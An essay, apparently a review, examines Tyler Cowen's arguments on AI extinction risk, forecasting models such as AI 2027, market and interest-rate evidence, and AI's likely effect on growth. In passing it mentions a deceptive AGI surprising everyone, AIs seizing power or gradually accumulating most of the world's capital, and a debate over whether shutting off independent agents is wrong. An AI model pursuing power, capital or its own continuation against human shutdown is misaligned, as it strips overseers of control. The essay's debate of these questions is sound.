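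Cowen discussed a draft of the paper in October 2023, in a post with the same title, *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). "We finally have a model of some of these claims," he conceded. That is close to the acknowledgment the Manifold question required, but a model of "some of these claims" is narrower than a model of existential risk. He also suggested changes that might soften the result. The economists assume constant returns to scale, so that doubling the inputs doubles the output, but rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep multiplying. In the draft, humans' only strategy is to destroy a rogue machine when they detect it, and Cowen wanted better contracts than that.

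This was the conversation he had asked for. Under the economists' assumptions, ordinary competition will not fix the problem unless people can see what their machines are doing, a result that is not obvious. But this does not give anyone a p(doom), because nobody knows how closely the assumptions match the real economy. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner instead take the probability of extinction as given and ask what a rational society would do about it. They find that even a low probability justifies spending heavily on safety, and that in some cases people would be better off never developing the technology. Their model is useful to someone who already has an estimate, but it cannot help anyone choose between 1 percent and 30 percent.

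### AI 2027 and peer review

The argument over models returned in 2025 with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that a small group of forecasters published that April. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. The forecasters also published a mathematical model of when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder," an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. One of their methods extended a trend found by the evaluation group METR, which measures AI systems by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person.

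In June a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, which Cowen quoted with approval in *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025). The most striking criticism concerned a curve that the forecasters considered about 40 percent likely. On this curve, each doubling of task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Infinitely many doublings would then take only forty months in total, so the AI would reach tasks of unlimited length by then even if, as titotal pointed out, today's AI could only manage tasks lasting nanoseconds. A simpler curve fitted the past equally well and gave drastically different predictions.

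Cowen said the episode vindicated his view that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling," and called the forecasters' first reply a "non-response." They later answered at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They thanked titotal, paid him $500 and admitted to a bug that had brought the forecast forward by about nine months. After all the corrections, including another critic's and a few of their own, the median date for a superhuman coder in one version of the model moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to about 30.

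They kept the accelerating curve. They argued that if an AI is better than people at tasks of every length, then by definition there is no limit to the length of task it can handle, so the curve must bend upward at some point. They also defended publishing a shaky model. Someone deciding whether to go to law school has to assume something about when AGI will arrive, and they thought "vibes+modeling" was better than vibes alone.

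Mowshowitz found Cowen's conclusion absurd. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he wrote that titotal was the peer and the critique was the review, and that traditional peer review is completely broken for this purpose. titotal found the problems within about two months of publication, faster than most journals complete a review. But one of the forecasters helped Cowen's case in a LessWrong comment on that post, admitting that the group had sent the timelines model to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario and that almost none of them had looked at it. The group also asked a few people to review the model, mainly to estimate its inputs, and nobody raised titotal's points. An editor who sent the model to two specialists would have had a good chance of catching the problems before a video about the scenario drew millions of views.

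This episode supports the case for formal modeling more strongly than the case for journals. titotal could find the errors because the forecasters had written down equations and released their code. Nobody could have checked a verbal prediction of "2027 or so" in the same way. But this has little bearing on doom, because the model estimated when AI would become superhuman at coding, and a two-year delay would make that AI safer only by giving people more time to prepare.

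### Betting against the market

Cowen also challenges effective altruists about their investments. In *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024), he praised them for mastering the details of subjects from mosquito nets to asteroids, but said he had never met one who understood finance equally well. He asked why, if they expected a catastrophe, they were not "short the market," meaning positioned to profit when prices fall.

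Many people who predict AI doom answer that nobody can collect on a bet that the world will end. Cowen replied in *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they could profit from signs of deterioration before the end, and perhaps send the money to Somalia for the last few years. At a conference in Berkeley, several people had insisted to him that there would be no signs, because a deceptive AGI would take everyone by surprise. Cowen argued that if markets will not fall even partly in advance, then twenty more years of evidence and argument will not persuade any more investors, and an argument that will never become more persuasive is probably weak.

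Investors could come to believe in AI doom without selling their shares, so that conclusion does not follow. Suppose everyone comes to believe that AI has a 20 percent chance of killing humanity soon. That alone would cut the expected value of future profits by a fifth. But if investors also expect AI to raise profits by 25 percent if humanity survives, and interest rates do not move, stock prices stay the same. If they expect profits to double, prices rise. Holding cash would not protect them, since extinction would make it as worthless as shares.

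The journalist Tom Chivers made a similar objection in 2026, which Cowen quoted that August in *Mistakes in financial economics*. Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously, which would make shorting a terrible idea, and sees a smaller chance that it kills everyone, which would make shorting pointless. Cowen answered that Chivers could keep his shares and also spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on out-of-the-money put options. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. If a stock index stands at 100, a put with a fixed price of 60 pays nothing unless the index falls below 60, and pays 20 if it falls to 40. Such puts are cheap because they rarely pay. Cowen thinks most doom scenarios pass through some terrible intermediate stage, when the owner could cash in.

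This is sensible advice for someone who expects a disaster to unfold slowly and visibly. It doesn't help someone who expects a sudden takeover, or who thinks AI companies will keep earning huge profits while people gradually lose control. The puts may also be too expensive. If a worrier thinks an AI crash has a 1 percent chance in any given year, they must pay about a hundred times their price to break even on that risk alone. He might accept somewhat less, because money is worth more in a crisis, but most options expire within a few years and he would have to keep buying new ones.

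Yglesias took up the question on 10 September, reporting that people worried about AI safety mostly give him bullish investment advice. He had done well by buying Nvidia at their suggestion, and regretted not taking their advice to get a job at Anthropic. Some of them recommend out-of-the-money calls, which pay off if the market rises a lot. They believe that AI will transform the world and that it might kill everyone, and the first belief matters more to an investor. Yglesias wrote that the opposing view in finance is that AI is a bubble. He still found it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their investments look so much like the optimists'.

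Cowen had already dismissed this kind of evidence in August. Shares tend to earn a normal return even for people whose theories are wrong, so in his view only a short position reveals what someone believes. He is right that gains on Nvidia are not evidence about extinction. They support the worriers' claim about how powerful AI would become, which he mostly shares. But he also suggested that people who will not buy the puts must know deep down that AI "really won't be that bad." People can believe in a risk without insuring against it, as many Californians do with earthquakes.

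### What interest rates can show

Bonds offer a cleaner test than shares, because a bond promises a fixed payment and its owner gets no part of an AI boom. Economists often describe the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation, with the formula

r = ρ + θg + δ

Here ρ is impatience, the extra return people want for waiting. g is the growth rate of consumption, and θ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so lenders can charge more interest. The last term, δ, is the yearly risk of extinction, which raises the rate because lenders want more if they may not be alive to be repaid.

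With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1, growth of 2 percent and no risk of extinction, r is 3 percent. If investors instead see a 20 percent chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, the yearly risk δ solves e^(−10δ) = 0.8. That makes δ about 2.2 percent and raises r to 5.2 percent. But r also rises to 5.2 percent if investors expect no extinction risk and growth of 4.2 percent. A high real rate is therefore consistent with fear of extinction or with hopes of faster growth, while a low rate is some evidence that investors expect neither.

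In the same example, a promise of $100 in ten years sells for about $74 at an interest rate of 3 percent. At 5.2 percent it sells for about $59, a fifth less, because the buyer now sees a one-in-five chance of never being paid. Someone who had bet against the bond would gain that $15 if other investors came to share his fear while markets were still open. If they never did, he would gain nothing, even if his fear was correct.

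Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, first presented in 2023. They found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth, as the formula predicts. Rates were then low, around 1.5 percent for ten-year American bonds, so they concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether aligned or not. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that people who discussed the interactive version of Carlsmith's model also saw the lack of any market reaction as a reason to doubt the higher estimates. In *Wednesday assorted links* on 16 September, Cowen (2026) passed on a related remark that bond rates "would go to the moon" in an all-or-nothing scenario.

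Low interest rates are better evidence than the missing puts, because they reflect the views of investors with trillions of dollars at stake, not what a few worriers do with their savings. They also fit Cowen's expectation that AI will raise growth only modestly. But even without AI, the formula gives a rate of 3 percent, twice the actual rate in early 2023, so the level of rates is a poor guide and changes are more informative. Investors can also all be wrong. A low rate shows that they do not expect an upheaval, but this is useful evidence only to the extent that they have thought about the possibility.

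### Superforecasters

In the 2024 post about markets, Cowen wrote that most intelligent North Americans with an interest in the subject had by then heard the arguments for doom and were "most decidedly not persuaded." The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 measured informed opinion more carefully. The Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts exchange arguments for months with 89 superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-range questions. At the end, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3 percent. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1 percent for superforecasters and 6 percent for experts.

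The superforecasters' figure supports Cowen's "distant possibility" better than anything in his essay. The two groups did not converge much, even though they agreed on many numerical forecasts about AI itself. The interactive model's builders, who cite the tournament, suspect that the superforecasters were influenced more by a general distrust of long abstract arguments than by a specific objection. Such distrust has served forecasters well on most subjects. But a good record of forecasting elections and wars a year or two ahead is weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction by 2100, and nobody would be left to mark a forecast wrong if extinction happened.

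Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared eighteen months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent in September.

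Todd scored forecasts of AI progress, not of extinction, and errors in the first justify only a limited correction to the second. Suppose a superforecaster arrived at a 0.38 percent risk of extinction by giving dangerously capable AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2100. If he now considers its arrival certain, his estimate doubles to 0.76 percent. For the same change to bring him to the experts' 3 percent, he would have to have originally given such AI only a 13 percent chance of arriving this century. Faster progress could also raise the risk by leaving less time for alignment research, but how much depends on how hard alignment is, and forecasters can predict revenue or test scores well without knowing that.

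## What they expect AI to do for growth, learning and science

Cowen rates the abilities of AI models about as highly as many of the people who fear them do. According to the Cato Institute, he joined Paul Krugman, Joseph Stiglitz and hundreds of others in signing a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. Yet in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he predicted that AI would raise economic growth by only about half a percentage point a year. He trusts AI researchers on what the models will be able to do and economists on how slowly people adopt new technologies, and he thinks each group is usually wrong about the other's subject.

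### The o3 claim

OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April 2025, and Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), "I think it is AGI, seriously." He told readers to ask the model lots of questions and consider how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He gave no test that others could apply. He dismissed benchmarks and said that AGI might be like pornography: "I know it when I see it." In a follow-up, quoted in New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025), he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics. He admitted that simple questions could trick it, and he did not mind if others refused to call it AGI.

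Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, rejected the argument as "half-assed" in *OpenAI's o3 and Tyler Cowen's Misguided AGI Fantasy* (2025). A post on the EA Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treated that score as conclusive evidence against Cowen, because the benchmark tests whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems. Neither one bad score nor a strong impression can settle whether a model matches people across most mental work. The term "Jagged AGI" fits what Cowen reported better than his own label does. The business professor Ethan Mollick, whom Willison (2025) quotes, suggested it for models that are superhuman in some areas and still need a human expert to catch their failures in others.

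Developers have since released far more capable models, so what people call o3 matters little now. A prediction in Cowen's post matters more for his wider argument. He wrote that AGI, however one defines it, is "not much of a social event per se," because people will take a long time to learn to use it properly.

### Why only half a point

His first reason is the cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. Factory workers produce far more in an hour than they did a century ago, but a string quartet still needs four players and the same amount of time to perform a piece. The players' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere or they will leave, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. As sectors with fast productivity growth become cheaper, the slow ones take a growing share of spending.

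The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives an example in which AI makes writing a hundred times faster, does nothing for construction, and only doubles the size of the economy. To see how, suppose there are 100 workers, each of whom can produce one article or one building a year, and people want equal numbers of both, so 50 write and 50 build. Once writing is a hundred times faster, one writer is enough and the other 49 can become builders. The economy then produces 99 of each, almost twice as many as before. Making writing even faster would add almost nothing, because nearly everyone is already building.

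In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Cowen guessed that government consumption is 18 percent of the American economy, health care almost 20 percent and education 6 or 7 percent. He said that these slow sectors, together with nonprofits, make up half the economy. That may be too high because the categories overlap: public schools count as both government and education, and many hospitals are nonprofits. In 2026 he still put the share at 40 to 50 percent. He expects these institutions to use AI late and badly, and thinks it would take about thirty years for new ones to replace them. He told one person who works on AI that the way to convince that person would be a visit to a Faculty Senate meeting.

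If half of the economy gains nothing from AI, the other half has to grow one percentage point faster to raise overall growth by half a point. That is a modest increase for the half that includes software and finance. If that half grew ten points faster, overall growth would at first rise by five points, and the cost disease would reduce that gain only gradually. So the cost disease alone can't justify Cowen's estimate of half a point, which also depends on AI doing fairly little for the faster-growing half.

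Cowen thinks people will hold back AI's effect on growth. He cites the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. It describes work in which the worst performer determines the result, as when basketball players keep scoring against a team's one weak defender. Where people and AIs work together, he expects the person to soon be the worst performer, so most of the AI's extra intelligence will be wasted. There are also obstacles outside the workplace. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves no more than before, patients will not get ten times as many drugs. They might get better ones, since companies could submit only their most promising ideas, but Cowen does not account for this.

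He also appeals to history. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 interview with the founder of an AI company, he said that better software and inventory management had raised American productivity growth by about half a percentage point between 1995 and 1998. He agreed that AI is a far better technology, but expected a similar gain because how quickly people adopt it limits growth. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity, which took up to forty years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) plots American income per person since 1870 against a line that rises by 2 percent a year. Cowen finds it remarkable that growth has stayed so close to 2 percent through all the inventions of that period. He admits that he cannot explain it and calls his half-point estimate for AI "very much a guess."

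This steadiness is a good reason to distrust forecasts of 20 percent growth. But growth was far slower for most of history, and Patel asked Cowen what he would have told a farmer in 2000 BC who thought bottlenecks would prevent anything like the Industrial Revolution. Cowen said he and the farmer would have agreed that it would take a long time. That is a fair answer about timing, but Cowen concedes by it that the rate can change.

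### What half a point is worth

If growth is 2.5 percent a year instead of 2 percent, people will be about 16 percent richer after thirty years. Lichtenberg reports that Cowen told an audience in New York in May 2026 that such growth would also make the $39 trillion national debt manageable. This may be too hopeful, because faster growth also tends to raise the interest the government pays.

Sixteen percent sounds small beside Cowen's other predictions. He told Sana that in thirty years people will feel they have lived in "two completely different worlds." He explains the difference by saying that growth statistics do not capture the most important changes. If researchers cure pancreatic cancer, the price of a cure falls from infinity to a finite sum, and nobody knows how to turn that into a growth rate. He expects that within about forty years there will be cures for basically everything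 that kills people. By then health care could be 30 to 40 percent of the economy, and since it is one of the slowest sectors, measured growth might still be modest.

Some of his disagreement with Silicon Valley is therefore about what GDP can measure. Someone who predicted that AI would transform medicine could be right even if growth never passes 2.5 percent.

### Could AI remove the bottlenecks?

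Patel mainly objected that the cost disease depends on a shortage of workers. Wages rise in barbershops because barbers could work elsewhere, but AI could give every barbershop a thousand times as many workers. In the example with 100 workers, this is like making the builders faster too, so that nothing limits growth. CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on economic growth* quotes him describing how robot factories could build more robot factories. The workforce would then no longer grow at the pace of human population, and economic growth could exceed 20 percent a year, which would double the economy in less than four years.

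Cowen replied that the cost disease is one case of a more general pattern, in which making one input plentiful causes the others to limit production more and makes extra units of the plentiful one worth less. He said that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce. His list of possible limits in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025) includes energy, regulation, data and "human stupidity." He also expects many people to oppose AI simply because they do not want to live in a different world.

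Patel pointed out that China had grown by about 10 percent a year for decades. Cowen answered that China started from an income of around $200 a head and had room to catch up with richer countries. This explains why America cannot grow in the same way today. But China shows that a country can build factories, roads and power stations very quickly when it knows what to build and its government wants them.

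Cowen and Patel also disagreed about population. In the growth models of the economist Charles Jones, people produce ideas that everyone else can use, so a larger population means more innovation. Patel argued that a billion AI researchers should have the same effect. Cowen doubted that even doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate, and noted that Renaissance Florence had only about 60,000 people. Yet he accepted that a world with a tenth of today's population could not support today's economy. He called this an odd asymmetry and did not really explain it. Although Patel drew on Jones's model, Jones is closer to Cowen on timing. Conversable Economist reports that Jones expects AI to add only modestly to growth in the medium term.

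In a long response to the interview, Mowshowitz accused Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, analogous to the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. More workers create more work, and he argued that people will likewise find new uses for more intelligence. He thought Cowen's forecast made sense only if AI progress fizzled out. He considered energy a plausible bottleneck, but thought that building enough of it to satisfy AI would itself mean a lot of growth.

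Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is surprisingly close to Cowen on growth. In Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), he predicted that American growth would be 3 to 5 percent ten years later. Cowen's extra half point, added to the 2.2 percent he gave as the average, makes 2.7 percent, just below Clark's low estimate. Clark's reasons were also similar. The part of the economy that AI speeds up starts small, and AI developers keep underestimating the physical world, as they did with self-driving cars. He had just read about robot hands that succeeded 60 percent of the time, and said he would not buy a butler that held his baby that reliably. He said he would be wrong if AI became able to automate and build factories at a high compounding rate, and admitted that he had consistently underestimated AI.

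Clark thought government might adopt AI faster than Cowen expected, because voters want change. Cowen asked how a department could replace half its staff with AI when it might first have to hire more people to manage the change. Clark answered that it could do so only once AI was powerful enough to help plan the change.

Most of Cowen's bottlenecks are points at which a person has to agree to something, such as approving a drug or trusting a machine. AI could help people make those decisions faster, but the fastest way to remove the bottlenecks would be to stop requiring human agreement. Cowen told Sana that some sectors will run on AI alone, though not most of the economy in the next twenty or thirty years. People who fear doom worry about AI running things alone, so his forecast partly assumes that humans stay in charge. An AI trying to seize power also would not need every hospital and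 university to adopt it first.

Evidence from 2026 is still inconclusive. Joel Hellermark, who interviewed Cowen for Sana, remarked that AI was hardly showing up in macroeconomic data. Cowen replied that employees who finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes keep the time they save as leisure, which nobody measures. He believes this gain is already fairly large, but that is hard to check. Spending on data centers does not settle the question either, because Cowen is predicting how much more people will produce each year by using the models. As Yglesias notes, the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, so counting all of that spending as extra growth would overstate its effect.

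Weak productivity gains in 2026 match Cowen's prediction. They are also compatible with Patel's view, since he expects explosive growth only after machines can do most work and build more machines.

### Tabarrok on scarce talent and medicine

Tabarrok has made an argument that implies larger gains for science than Cowen expects. As Patel retold it, the American labor force has about 164 million people, so if one worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has only 164,000 geniuses to divide among all fields. If 5 percent of them, about 8,000, work in medical research, doubling that number would mean taking another 8,000 from other fields. AI that could do the same work would supply the equivalent of another 8,000, and then more, without taking anyone away. Cowen told Patel that he disagreed with Tabarrok's post, because a higher IQ raises wages surprisingly little and great success depends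 on a rare combination of qualities. But wages are a poor measure of what a scientist contributes, since the inventor of a vaccine, for example, collects only a small part of its value.

Cowen's objection that slow drug approval will limit growth is harder to answer, and the two men agree more here, though Tabarrok treats the delay as something to reform. He has argued for years that the FDA is too slow, and that people who die waiting for a good drug get much less attention than the victims of a bad one. If AI produces many more promising drugs, each year of delay will lead to more deaths.

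They discussed AI's effects on health care, education and jobs in a conversation with OpenAI's Wyatt Thomson, which Tabarrok (2026) recommended to the blog's readers in *Tyler and Alex Speak to OpenAI*. According to the summary of The a16z Show's *Tyler Cowen & Alex Tabarrok on AI, Jobs, and Economic Growth*, they argued that growth remains the key variable and that earlier technologies created new industries even as they disrupted old jobs. Cowen expects one of the new jobs to be running experiments. He told Sana that AI will generate more biological ideas than anyone can test by simulation, so millions of people, most of them without doctorates, will have to test them in the real world. He also thought AI would solve many of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but doubted that this would raise living standards much until people turned the results into products, which means dealing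 with regulation, testing and the need to win people's trust.

### Teaching with AI and writing for it

Cowen finds universities especially frustrating. He told Patel that if a committee at a mid-tier state university had to plan for AI in the curriculum, its report would sound like GPT-4. He told the New York audience that professors complain about cheating, but students are giving AI tasks they won't be doing in two or three years anyway. "Don't blame the cheaters," he said. This goes too far, because a student who has never learned to construct an argument may be unable to tell whether the machine's argument is good.

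Cowen and Tabarrok's paper *How to Learn and Teach Economics with Large Language Models, Including GPT* (2023) explains how to write effective prompts, and how teachers and students can use the models to work through economic problems, write exams and develop ideas. Education may also be where the cost disease is easiest to escape. Coey (2025) points out that Baumol thought the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. A good AI tutor could similarly draw students away from slow universities, even if none of them reformed. If the tutor were nearly free, GDP might fall while people learned more.

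Cowen has also begun publishing books with AI alongside them. He released *GOAT: Who is the Greatest Economist of all Time and Why Does it Matter?* free online in 2023 with a chatbot that could answer questions about it. *The Marginal Revolution* (Cowen, 2026), a monograph of about 40,000 words, comes with Claude beside the text, though Cowen wrote all of it himself. It is about marginalism, the idea that people decide by weighing one more unit of something. Water, for example, usually costs less than diamonds, even though nobody can live without it, because most people already have plenty and one more glass adds little. Cowen expects marginalism to dwindle as economists turn to machine learning, which can make good predictions without any theory that people find intuitive.

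His main example is language. The developers of language models mostly ignored linguists and philosophers, he writes, and still produced better models of language than almost anyone had expected. New Savanna's *Tyler Cowen has thrown in the towel* (2026) objects that nobody understands how the models work, so building one is not the same as understanding language. The objection is sound, but a science can change its methods without that understanding, and many economists would accept an accurate forecast they could not explain.

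Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #162*, gave up on the monograph after ten pages and questioned its chatbot instead. He had hoped Cowen would explain why thinking on the margin is often a bad guide to a world with sufficiently powerful AI. The two disagree about growth in the same way. Cowen asks how much more intelligence would add to an economy that otherwise resembles today's, and estimates a small gain. Mowshowitz expects AI to change the rest of the economy as well. Cowen's forecast relies heavily on marginalism, which is a little odd given that he predicts its decline.

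Cowen told Patel that he wrote *GOAT* mostly for AIs, and that anyone who does not write for them is "an idiot." Future models will read his work, which will shape how they see him, and he half-jokingly called this his immortality. He thinks writing about doom could shape models too. In the Sana interview he compared people who write about evil AI to parents whose child overhears them worrying that he will grow up to be Hitler. He said most such children would turn out fine, but he saw no reason to raise the risk. Mowshowitz accepts part of this. He urged Anthropic to rename its Mythos model because some people associated the word with the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and he thinks such associations affect how models behave. But developers choose what to train on, and Eliezer Yudkowsky says they should filter out the evil material. That would let people keep discussing the danger openly.

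Cowen also expects his AI readers to have money. He told Patel that they will hold a lot of cryptocurrency because people will not give them bank accounts, at least at first. He and Clark discussed agents that nobody owns, such as one that a philanthropist builds and then disowns. Cowen suggested that AIs might write their own body of law, and that an independent agent should either have enough capital to pay for the harm it causes or be "hunted down and shut off." Clark replied that if such agents have moral standing, shutting them off could be a serious wrong. Mowshowitz counts AIs gradually acquiring most of the world's capital as one way they could take over. Cowen's rule would not prevent this, because the richest agents would meet its requirements most easily.
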